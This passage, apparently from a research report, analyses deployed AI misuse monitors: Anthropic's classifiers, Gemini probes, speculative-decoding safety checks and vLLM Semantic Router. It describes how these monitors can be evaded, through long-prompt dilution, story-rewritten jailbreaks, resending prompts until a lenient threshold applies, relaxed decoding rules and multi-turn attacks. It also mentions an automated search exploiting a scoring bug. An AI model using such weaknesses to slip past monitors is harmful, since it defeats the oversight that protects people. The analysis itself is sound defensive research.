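The computing budget affected the choice of classifier, though it did not directly enter the threshold calculation. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate, but they moved from Sonnet to the smaller Haiku to reduce overhead. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the production classifiers might be less robust than the ones in the public red-teaming challenge because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. This is the clearest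 evidence in Anthropic's documents that cost and customer convenience limited how much the monitor could catch.

So far, though, this is evidence of a trade-off rather than drift. Anthropic reported new attack results with each version, and when it found a gap in 2025, it tried a classifier that cost 50% more. Refusals did not fall at every step either, since the production system refuses 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade before it, or about 140 more requests per million.

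Anthropic's announcement of the 2026 system reports an 87% fall in refusals, a more flattering figure that compares the new 0.05% rate with the 0.38-point rise in the 2025 study. Compared with the original design's 0.073% refusal rate in production, the fall is about a third. An average over all traffic also hides which users are refused most. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals for chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe was more likely than the external classifier to flag harmless science. A biologist could be refused regularly even if other users almost never are, and a company that watches only the overall rate might not notice.

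The limits are looser when a flag doesn't interrupt anyone. Anthropic runs other classifiers after the reply has gone out, and according to the 2025 safeguards report, these can perform better because they face fewer constraints on computation and delay. Self-assessment works with a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the refusal rate that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues allowed on WildChat, although the two figures come from different data. It gives each conversation a priority for human review, so a mistake takes up some of a reviewer's time but the customer still gets an answer. However, a person with a harmful request also gets an answer, and Anthropic can only respond afterward.

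## Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

Google also runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, its family of language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to tell from harmless requests, because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. The researchers estimated that having a comparably capable model read every request could double the cost of serving it. Running a probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they studied, costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Flash read the request again.

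However, probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough to hold the code of several programs, and the simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks that the researchers placed in such prompts. Training on long prompts largely solved the problem but was 22 times more expensive. The activations for so many tokens do not fit in the memory of Google's AI chips, so the training software has to keep swapping them in and out. The researchers therefore looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

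### How a probe combines token scores

The simplest design averages the scores of all the tokens:

S = (s1 + s2 + … + sn) / n

Here s1 to sn are the scores of the n tokens. As Anthropic's researchers had also found, a short harmful passage hardly changes the average of a very long prompt. An attention probe also learns to give each token a weight, a, which is larger for tokens that matter more to the decision:

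S = (a1 × s1 + … + an × sn) / (a1 + … + an)

This works until the harmless tokens are so numerous that they outweigh the harmful ones despite their small weights. MultiMax, one of the new designs, avoids averaging and keeps only the highest score:

S = max(s1, …, sn)

The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest of these averages:

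W(t) = (a(t−9) × s(t−9) + … + a(t) × s(t)) / (a(t−9) + … + a(t))

S = max W(t)

The real probes first pass the activations through a small neural network, and the standard versions do ten such calculations with different learned weights.

Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens that each score 8, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with a total score above 0. Suppose also that attention gives harmful tokens 400 times the weight of harmless ones. The designs then produce these scores:

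| Design | 100-token prompt | 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 7.9 | −0.9 |
| MultiMax | 8 | 8 |
| Rolling window | 8 | 8 |

All four designs catch the attack in the short prompt, but only MultiMax and the rolling window catch it in the long one.

MultiMax has the opposite weakness, because a single misjudged token is enough to flag a prompt. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing one, while a 900,000-token prompt has a chance of about 59%. The rolling window gives some protection. A window with one token that scores 8 and nine that score −1 averages −0.1 if the weights are equal, so the probe does not flag the prompt.

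### The test on cyber misuse

The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and deliberately tested them on different kinds of text. The ordinary prompts in the test came from a different Google product and were all about coding. To make long prompts, they surrounded a request with public code, placing attacks at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. They also tested the probes on conversations that gradually turned malicious and on attacks disguised with published jailbreak techniques. To check for false positives, they included harmless security questions, such as how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

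For the set they call adaptive red teaming, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each attack as part of a story. They counted a rewritten attack only if Gemini's answer to it was at least as harmful as the answer that a version without safety training gave to the original request. This excluded attacks that the rewriting had made harmless.

They compared the new probes with older designs and with Gemini models that they had prompted to act as classifiers:

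| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Anthropic's running average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
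| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 0.4% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Rolling window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.41% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The rolling-window probe did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. MultiMax caught almost every long attack but also flagged about one in 13 harmless long prompts. A larger version flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

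Anthropic's running average, which also keeps the highest value it reaches, had the same problem with false positives. The comparison may be unfair to it because the researchers had tuned their training settings for larger probes. On public datasets, their averaging probe had a median score of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an earlier study's linear classifier (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

The long-attack results also come from a fairly small sample of 436 attacks, because the researchers discarded most of their long attacks after shorter versions had appeared in the training data. The gap between 3% and 88% is far too large to be chance, but a difference of one or two percentage points is only a handful of prompts.

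The researchers describe their probes as better than language models in one passage and as comparable to Flash and Pro in another. Their results support the second, more modest description. Flash had the lowest overall error and Pro the second lowest, at 2.21%, although the probes' results have large uncertainty. The probes clearly outperformed Flash-Lite on long attacks, even though Flash-Lite is a full language model and costs far more to run.

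Adaptive attacks remained a serious weakness. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because each attack in the test was a single attempt with no feedback. The researchers tried giving the attacking model up to ten rounds of feedback, but this worked no better than repeating the first round independently. They acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

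### Weights for false positives and misses

To choose a threshold, the researchers minimized a weighted average of error rates on a separate set of prompts. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions. The overall error in the table uses the same weights:

E = (50 × A + 5 × M + 2 × H) / 57

A is the average share of ordinary prompts that a probe flags, M is the average share of attacks it misses over five test sets, and H is the average share of harmless security questions it flags. For the rolling-window probe, A is about 1%, M is 16.5% and H is 9.1%, so E is about 2.6%.

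These weights make one percentage point of false positives count as much as ten points of missed attacks. How that compares a single false positive with a single missed attack depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, then among a million prompts, one more point of false positives means about 10,000 more harmless prompts flagged, while ten more points of misses means 100 more attacks let through. The formula counts these as equally bad, so it treats one missed attack as being as bad as 100 false positives. If only one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, the ratio is 10,000 to one. The researchers do not give the frequency of attacks, so readers can infer little from the weights about how much Google cares about a missed attack.

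The researchers' decision to change the weight on missed attacks during the project is more informative. They raised it from 1 to 5 after finding that the probes missed far too many. For the rolling-window probe, this reduced misses from 10% to 3% on long attacks and from 70% to 42% on adaptive ones. False positives on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7%. The displacement hypothesis instead predicts more misses and fewer false positives. However, this was a research setting, and the thresholds in live Gemini may be quite different.

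The formula also gives little weight to adaptive attacks, which are one of five attack sets. Another version of the rolling-window probe, which takes the highest token score when in use, missed 23% of adaptive attacks and had a slightly lower overall error. The researchers preferred the original because the other version's results were much more uncertain. Cutting adaptive misses from 42% to 23% lowers E by only 0.34 points, and a rise of 0.8 points in false positives on ordinary short prompts would cancel that gain. A team trying only to lower E could reasonably leave adaptive attacks for later.

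### The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash

The researchers then combined the rolling-window probe with Flash in a cascade. As in the design by McKenzie and colleagues, only uncertain prompts go to the second stage, here those with probe scores between two thresholds. The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and the researchers report that it missed fewer attacks than Flash.

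The researchers give inconsistent figures for the saving. In the main results, they report that 8% of prompts go to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3%, and elsewhere they put the cascade's cost at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's. By any of these figures, the cascade costs less than a tenth as much as using Flash for every prompt. The accuracy gain is less certain, because the error bars overlap and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data. Using Pro as the second stage cost more and worked worse.

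A cascade alone would not have solved the long-prompt problem, so the researchers had to fix the probe itself. In the invented example, the averaging probe gives the long attack a score of −1.0, the same as a completely harmless prompt, so the attack would probably never reach Flash.

Long prompts also complicate the budget, since Flash has to process about as many tokens to check one prompt of 900,000 tokens as to check 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens. A team under pressure to cut computing costs would have a reason to send fewer long prompts to Flash, though nothing suggests that Google has done this.

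A strict spending limit can create another weakness. Suppose one pair of thresholds sends 2% of prompts to Flash, the next useful pair sends 6%, and the company can afford 4%. It can get the best average result within that limit by choosing between the pairs at random for each prompt. But an attacker can then resend a prompt until it gets the more lenient treatment. The researchers show that the cascade with the lowest error needs no randomness, so the problem arises only when a company aims for a particular cost instead.

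### An automated search for better probes

Google DeepMind also looked for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early design was essentially MultiMax, which AlphaEvolve had found on its own. The last design used both the highest and the lowest token scores.

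The researchers report that, on the data they used to judge the search, it closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and a perfect one. In the main test, the overall error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. This result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-window probe that people had designed. Some of the apparent progress during the search was probably luck, because the same design can score better or worse depending on the random numbers used at the start of training.

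The search was practical partly because probes take so little compute to train. The researchers saved the activations once and trained each design on them without running Gemini again, so a small group of chips was enough. Training every design on long prompts would have taken much more compute. This partly supports the idea that sharing computation makes a monitor easier to improve, although here it saved compute during research, not while serving customers.

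An automated search also optimizes whatever its designers measure. This one weighted a percentage point of false positives on ordinary prompts 50 times as heavily as a point of missed attacks, compared with ten times in the final formula. In a separate experiment, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts that generate jailbreaks. The scoring program counted a missing response as a success, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers corrected the scoring, and the jailbreak success rate eventually rose from 20% to 26%. The displacement hypothesis concerns people, who can notice that a measure has gone wrong, but they have fewer chances to notice when a company automates the tuning of a monitor.

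### Staff, coverage and later releases

The study's acknowledgements are the best public clue to how much labor the probes required. They list 15 people who worked on adding probes to live versions of Gemini, as part of a group called Gemini Introspection. That is twice the number of authors, though some may have spent only a few days on it. The study omits the budget, who maintains the probes, how often Google retrains them, the thresholds in live use, and the share of Gemini traffic that the probes cover.

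The probes are cheap enough to run on every request, and the researchers present this low cost as the main reason to use them. But like Anthropic's classifiers, the probes still cost more than no monitor, so they are an equally weak test of the funding hypothesis.

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public in October 2026, it described a broader set of protections in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to an Italian news report on the announcement, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google analyzes each request in the context of the conversation, uses internal components to detect harmful inputs that look innocent, monitors the model's reasoning, and can stop a conversation that becomes harmful. The internal components could well be probes, but the news report does not name the technique. Monitoring the reasoning goes beyond the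 January study, which looked only at inputs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on the coverage and robustness of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks.

Other companies have since gone further with probes for cyber misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model, Beam. The probe carries information forward from token to token, and the researchers trained it on more than a million labeled passages from long agent sessions. Because the labels apply to passages instead of whole conversations, the probe can learn to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, with each allowed to flag up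 to 5% of harmless sessions.

In a replay of earlier attacks on Beam, the probe would have cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but those attackers had no chance to adapt to it. Alfano and colleagues measured only a 0.6% loss in Beam's output speed with 64 simultaneous users. That figure does not include the cost of the extra graphics processor that ran the probe or of labeling a million passages.

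## Speculative decoding and safety checks

The probes at Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI share computation with the model that answers the request. Speculative decoding, which makes that model write faster, gives a monitor more computation to share. A small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google uses the method in its AI Overviews in Search. Researchers have attached safety probes to this process and used it to steer replies away from harm, but in their studies they do not name any company that runs such a monitor in a live product.

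### How speculative decoding works

A language model normally needs one full run for every token it writes. The chips spend much of each run fetching the model's parameters from memory, which leaves some of their capacity for arithmetic idle. Checking five tokens in one run can therefore take about as long as producing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this spare capacity as follows:

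1. The small model, called the draft model, proposes γ tokens one after another. It gives each possible token x a probability q(x).
2. The large model processes all the proposed tokens in one run, which yields its own probability p(x) at each position.
3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each proposed token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals. It draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
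5. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one extra token from p.

The text that comes out has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose someone makes a harmful request, and the reply can start with only three words. In this invented example, the large model usually refuses and the draft model usually complies:

| First word | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Accepted from draft | Added by redrawing | Total |
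|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (can't help) | 70% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| "Sure" | 10% | 60% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| "The" | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The same holds for any p and q. The draft model proposes x with probability q(x), and the software accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), so accepted proposals produce x with probability min(p(x), q(x)). The probability of a rejection is the sum of the positive part of p − q. The rescaling divides by the same sum, so the two cancel, and redrawing adds p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), which brings the total to p(x).

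The speed depends on the acceptance rate, α, which is the average chance that the software accepts a proposed token. Each run of the large model yields one token for certain, a second with probability α, a third with probability α², and so on. If acceptances are independent, the expected number is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this is about 3.36 tokens per large-model run. If each draft-model run takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model run, the speed-up is the number of tokens per large-model run divided by 1 + γc. In this example, the speed-up is 2.8 if c is 0.05. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters.

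Some pairs of models have acceptance rates below 0.8. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports rates between 0.52 for mathematics and 0.57 for chat when a model with 1 billion parameters drafts for one with 7 billion. At a rate of 0.54, drafting four tokens at a time yields only about 2.1 tokens per run of the larger model.

The method saves time and memory traffic but requires more arithmetic. In the first example, the large model processes five positions for every 3.36 tokens it keeps, which is about 49% more arithmetic than normal. The method can still cut costs because the same machines serve more requests. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that an 80% acceptance rate lets a company produce 66% more tokens with Llama 3 70B, and twice as many with the 405-billion-parameter version, at the same cost per token.

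### Exact and relaxed acceptance

With the exact rule, a badly behaved draft model can slow the reply but can't make it more harmful. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this by training a draft model to prefer harmful answers. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token, the large model's 4,006 outputs were identical to those it gave with an ordinary draft model. In a separate comparison of speculative and ordinary decoding, rounding differences changed about 9% of 2,859 outputs, but only 10 moved between safe and unsafe.

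The guarantee also means that a safer draft model can't make the replies safer unless the company changes the acceptance rule.

Companies may also relax the rule for speed, accepting some tokens that the exact rule would narrowly reject. One way is to add a fixed amount to the acceptance probability. If that amount is 0.3 in the invented example, the software accepts a proposed "Sure" 47% of the time instead of 17%. The reply then starts with "Sure" in 28% of cases instead of 10%, and with "I" in about 56% instead of 70%. Redrawing no longer corrects the difference, because it compensates only for the exact rule's acceptance probabilities.

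Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested six relaxed rules on models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They measured how much of the large model's advantage over the draft model survived, so 100% means as good as the large model and 0% means as bad as the draft model. With Qwen3-8B as the large model, exact decoding kept about 97% of the advantage both on safety tests and on coding and mathematics. The relaxed rules kept 90% on coding and mathematics but only 74% on safety. Under these rules, jailbreaks succeeded about 26% of the time on average, compared with 10.5% for the large model alone. The Llama models showed a similar pattern.

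Safety suffers more because a refusal depends heavily on the first few words, while errors in a mathematical solution can occur anywhere. The researchers therefore applied the exact rule to the start of the reply and a relaxed rule to the rest. Applying the exact rule to just the first token restored almost all of Qwen's lost resistance to jailbreaks, while Llama needed it for the first four tokens. The average effect on speed was close to zero for both models.

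Kadadekar tested a different relaxed rule, called typical acceptance, in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and found no loss of safety. For each pair of models, the rule changed the safety or accuracy score of at most four of 953 answers. Both studies used temperature zero, so their results probably differ because the two rules depart from the exact rule by different amounts. Kadadekar's test could also have missed differences smaller than about seven or eight percentage points for a single pair of models.

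These results show how displacement could happen without anyone deciding to weaken a safeguard. An engineer might relax the rule until scores on coding or mathematics begin to fall. In several of the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, those scores began to fall when the software was accepting about 70% of proposals, but safety often began to fall at about 30%.

### Three ways to add a safety check

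Researchers have connected speculative decoding, or the similar idea of working ahead before a check has finished, with safety in three ways:

| Method | What it shares | Extra work | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations and stored states from drafting and checking | A very small classifier, sometimes with a few runs of one layer | None, unless the company acts on the score |
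| Steering | The draft model and the large model's checking run | Training a safer draft model or a scoring model, and sometimes writing parts of the reply again | Changes the probabilities of tokens |
| Parallel check | Time during which the model is already writing | A separate classifier, plus discarded text when a check fails | None for replies that pass; the others stop |

### A probe on the draft head

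Some large models use a draft head instead of a separate draft model. A draft head is a small extra layer that takes the large model's activations and guesses the next tokens. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) turned such heads into classifiers. They gave the head a set of learned numbers in place of the latest token, and a linear classifier turned the head's output into a score.

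The draft head already has key-value states for the whole conversation in memory, so it can use that context without processing the text again. The probe runs the head one to five extra times, then discards the result so drafting is unaffected. The researchers trained fewer than about 20,000 parameters for each task. They estimate that each additional monitor requires less than 1% as much computation as the main model, but they base this on a formula rather than timings of a working system.

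In a test of whether prompts in several languages were safe, the best of these probes on Qwen3.5-27B was right 78.2% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini scored 78.1%, and two specialized safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 74.5% and 67.3%. The probe had an advantage because it had trained on 10,000 prompts from the same collection. On MiniCPM4.1-8B, the best such probe scored 65.8%, below both specialized classifiers.

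The speculative probe did better than MultiMax, one of the designs that Google DeepMind tested, when both were moved to a different collection of prompts without retraining. On Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 79%, while MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69%.

Even so, 78% accuracy is low for a monitor that acts alone. If the probe made mistakes equally often on the harmful and harmless halves of the test set, it would flag about 22% of harmless prompts, compared with the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's production probe escalates. At that threshold, the second stage of a cascade would have to check a lot of traffic.

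The design fits the funding hypothesis, because a team that improves the draft head for speed may also improve the monitor. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov found better detection with heads trained together with the main model, though they couldn't separate this effect from differences between the models. Depending on the draft head is also a risk, because speculative decoding needs spare arithmetic capacity and a company might switch it off when its machines are busy. The probe would then lose the stored states it relies on.

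### Steering the reply

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a probe with steering. The draft model writes a whole step of reasoning, and the large model grades it from 0 to 9. Only steps that get a 9 are kept, and the large model rewrites the others. This is faster than checking individual tokens but does not exactly preserve the large model's output distribution. During the grading run, a small probe also reads the large model's activations at the end of the step and scores the step's safety.

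If the safety score is too low, the software deletes the step and inserts a reminder to refuse harmful requests. The draft model then writes 20 alternatives, and the software keeps the one with the highest safety score. If each alternative independently had a 10% chance of being safe, the chance that at least one was safe would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

The researchers tested the system with seven kinds of jailbreak:

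| | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success without a defense | 65% | 51% |
| Jailbreak success with SafeSpec | 7% | 7% |
| Refusals of harmless but sensitive questions, without and with SafeSpec | 1%, 10% | 3%, 12% |
| Speed-up with SafeSpec | 2.06 times | 1.76 times |
| Speed-up from the same method without the safety part | 2.14 times | 1.81 times |

The safety part slowed harmless work by only 3% to 4%. This figure comes from mathematics and science questions, which rarely trigger the probe. When a question does trigger it, the system takes longer because it writes 20 alternatives. The second attempt matters because the probe makes many mistakes. When the system refused after every flag instead, jailbreaks on Qwen almost never succeeded, but it also refused 73% of the harmless sensitive questions.

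Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, used the draft model itself to make replies safer. They trained TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to refuse even when a reply had already started harmfully. The system then combines its probabilities with those of the large model:

combined = large + a × (small − large)

For the Llama 2 models, TinyLlama's weight, a, starts at 0.3 in ordinary conversations and 0.8 when the system detects possible harm. If the large model assigns a refusal a 10% probability and TinyLlama assigns it 90%, the combined probability is 34% in the first case and 74% in the second. The system also changes which tokens it considers. In ordinary conversations it mostly keeps tokens that both models rank highly, but when it detects possible harm it includes the top choices of either model.

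The warning sign is the share of TinyLlama's proposals that the system accepts in every seven tokens, which speculative decoding already tracks. A low share suggests that TinyLlama would refuse the request while the large model would comply. It could also mean that the text is difficult for a small model, since acceptance rates vary by subject even among harmless requests.

The researchers tested attacks in which someone writes the first 20 tokens of a harmful reply and has the model continue. The attacks' success rate fell from 32% to 5% on Llama 2 13B and from 69% to 10% on Vicuna-7B. Compared with ordinary decoding, time per token fell by 29% on Llama and 8% on Vicuna. The researchers did not report the speed of plain speculative decoding, so it is unknown how much time the safety part adds. Llama's mathematics score also fell, from 32.3% to 26.5%. These models were already old in 2025,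 and a draft model this small might reduce a much stronger model's abilities more.

A scoring model can steer decoding too. In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025), a separate model gives each drafted step a score between 0 and 1. The software keeps steps that score at least 0.7 and has the large model rewrite the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter draft model and a 72-billion-parameter large model, this method solved 88.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 85.6% for the large model alone, and used nearly 4.4 times less computation. On general requests, another version did worse than its large model alone, winning 19% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo while the large model won 24%. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) describes a related method that cut delay by up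 to 28%, also on reasoning problems.

Neither study measured safety, but a company could replace the quality score with a safety score. The threshold would then control both cost and safety, because each rejected step requires work from the large model. A company trying to save money would therefore have an incentive to reject fewer steps, whereas it has an incentive to flag more requests when flagged requests go to a cheaper model.

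### Checking while the model writes

A company can also start generating a reply before a safety check has finished and discard the text if the check fails. Like speculative decoding, this involves doing work early that may not be used, but it doesn't need a draft model.

Suppose a safety check takes 0.3 seconds, the model generates 100 tokens a second, and one request in 1,000 fails the check. If the model waits for the check, all 1,000 responses are delayed by 0.3 seconds. If the model starts generating during the check, the company processes one prompt unnecessarily and discards about 30 tokens. The classifier uses the same amount of computation either way, so when flags are rare, checking in parallel removes the delay for very little extra computation.

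*Trust The Typical* (2026) describes a guard that runs inside vLLM. While the model writes, vLLM passes batches of unfinished replies to a safety classifier and stops any reply the classifier flags. Running the classifier inside vLLM avoids sending text to a separate service, and the researchers report that each check adds less than a millisecond of delay. The guard shares vLLM's software and scheduling but still needs its own classifier.

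Text discarded after a failed safety check is harmless only if nobody has seen or used it. A company can hold back the first part of a reply until the check finishes, which brings back some of the delay whenever the check is slow. Alternatively, it can show the text immediately and accept that a user may read part of a harmful answer. An agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file by the time the check fails, and stopping the reply doesn't undo that.

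## Developer software that combines cost routing with safety screening

Outsiders can't inspect how Anthropic or Google connects a monitor to its serving system, but some developer software has public code and documentation. vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source companion to vLLM, chooses which model answers each request, as ChatGPT's router does for OpenAI's models. It also looks for jailbreaks and personal data, and the classifiers for both tasks share a small language model. Developers who host their own model can attach probes to it instead, and those who build agents can use the guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK.

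### How vLLM Semantic Router works

When a request arrives, the router first computes a set of signals about it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe thirteen types. Some, such as keywords, length and language, take less than a millisecond. Others, such as subject and difficulty, need a small neural network and typically take 15 to 60 milliseconds. The operator writes rules that combine the signals, for example to send hard mathematics questions to one of two strong models. If a rule allows several models, the router picks the one with the highest value of

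quality − λ × cost

where λ is how much the operator cares about cost. Suppose a strong model has an estimated quality of 0.90 and costs 16 cents, while a cheap one has a quality of 0.80 and costs 0.2 cents. With λ at 0.005, the strong model wins by 0.82 to 0.80. With λ at 0.01, the cheap one wins by 0.80 to 0.74.

The operator has to write safety rules separately from this formula, and a low price can't outweigh them. The jailbreak classifier gives each request a confidence score, and if the score passes a threshold, a high-priority rule can send back a ready-made reply without calling any model. The personal-data classifier labels individual words, so a clinic can permit names but block social security numbers. A rule can also restrict sensitive requests to models on the company's own machines.

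The router computes only the signals that its rules use, which cuts the time for this step by 50% to 70% in typical setups. If no rule uses the jailbreak signal, the jailbreak classifier never runs. Liu and colleagues describe a cost-optimized setup for a developer tool that uses difficulty, similarity to example texts, and keywords as signals, with no jailbreak or personal-data check.

The design puts safety ahead of savings in how it reuses stored answers. The router can reuse an answer when a new request closely resembles an old one, but it searches for a stored answer only after the safety checks, even though searching first would save more computation.

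### What the classifiers share

The classifiers share a base model, and each has an adapter, a small set of extra weights for its own task. Six separate classifiers would take up 3,438 megabytes of memory, while one base model with six adapters takes up 575. Each task still needs its own full pass through the base model, so adding a safety check takes almost no extra memory but as much computation as another standalone classifier. Liu and colleagues make this point in a later paper, correcting the January release notes from vLLM (2026), which said that one pass served every task.

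The safety checks seem to slow routing, although Liu and colleagues also write that the checks add no delay because they run at the same time as the other classifiers. On an AMD graphics processor, one classifier took 6 milliseconds to process 512 tokens, and three running "in parallel" took 19. For 4,096 tokens, the times were 58 and 167 milliseconds. The three seem to have run one after another. Operators therefore have a reason to switch off the jailbreak and personal-data checks, since doing so might make routing about three times faster.

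Errors in routing can also weaken the safety checks. Liu and colleagues suggest a strict jailbreak threshold of 0.4 for financial questions and a looser 0.65 for everything else. If the subject classifier fails to recognize a financial question, a jailbreak that scores 0.5 gets through. Such mistakes may be common. Red Hat (2026) tested a router that used a standard pretrained model to sort requests into four tiers, and it sent one in five to the wrong tier.

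For attacks spread over several messages, the router has a second method, which compares each message with stored examples:

score = similarity to the closest jailbreak example − similarity to the closest harmless example

The method flags a conversation if any user message scores at least 0.10. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker has to send at least one message that looks adversarial. However, the method scores each message separately, so it would miss a plan spread over innocent-looking messages.

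### Measured savings and unmeasured safety

The main evidence for the savings comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Reason*. Their version of the router decided whether a model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, should reason step by step before answering. They tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions in 14 subjects:

| | With router | Without router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.6% | 48.3% |
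| Average time per answer | 13.1 seconds | 24.8 seconds |
| Average tokens per answer | 888 | 1,722 |

The router cut time by 47% and tokens by 48.5%, and accuracy rose in 11 of the 14 subjects. But Wang and colleagues had also trained the subject classifier on about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, roughly as many as the benchmark contains, so these results probably overstate the router's benefits. vLLM has an open issue about the default subject classifier's poor performance on unfamiliar data.

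The same study describes training classifiers on jailbreaks and on about 50,000 examples of personal data, but its evaluation covers only MMLU-Pro. Liu and colleagues report the speed and memory use of the later classifiers, but not what share of jailbreaks they catch or how many harmless requests they flag. Their end-to-end tests check that the router blocks a jailbreak and detects personal data, which confirms that the parts are connected but doesn't measure how well they work. The safety functions have therefore been evaluated much less rigorously than the savings. The evaluation of the later routing features is also incomplete, since Liu and colleagues were still preparing a comparison of the selection algorithms.

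vLLM recommends a jailbreak threshold of 0.8 to 0.9 for "high-security categories" in its documentation, but warns that thresholds in this range may miss subtle attacks. An operator who followed this advice would detect jailbreaks least reliably in the categories that most need protection.

### Upkeep of routing and safety features

The release records give some support to the funding hypothesis. In March 2026, version 0.2 moved eight classifiers to a newer base model that covers more than 1,800 languages, according to Red Hat (2026). These included the jailbreak and personal-data classifiers, so the same work upgraded both safety screening and routing. AMD, which sells chips for running models, has sponsored the project with computing resources.

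Features that serve only routing or only safety have developed at different speeds. In January, vLLM planned both new algorithms for choosing models and safety checks that work across a whole conversation. Version 0.2 had 11 selection algorithms, and by June there were 13. In June, vLLM (2026) also announced that version 0.3 had added safety checks that scan a user's earlier messages. But in July, when vLLM (2026) last checked its roadmap for the second half of the year against the code, the roadmap still listed a score that builds up over a conversation as unassigned research.

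The roadmap does give security some attention. Of the 24 open issues under security and code quality, 13 had an owner or a place in another milestone, compared with 7 of the 20 under signals and model quality. But most of the security issues are about protecting the router itself, for example by requiring a login for its management tools. None of the 20 issues under signals and model quality mentions jailbreak or personal-data detection, while several mention subject, difficulty or image classification. Some general tasks, such as calibrating thresholds and researching a new base model, could also improve the safety classifiers.

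Maintainers fix routing signals thoroughly when real traffic exposes a fault. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) describes an image signal that was wrong 82% of the time and scored medical X-rays closer to semiconductors than to medicine. The signal also did not reliably recognize identity documents, which matters for privacy.

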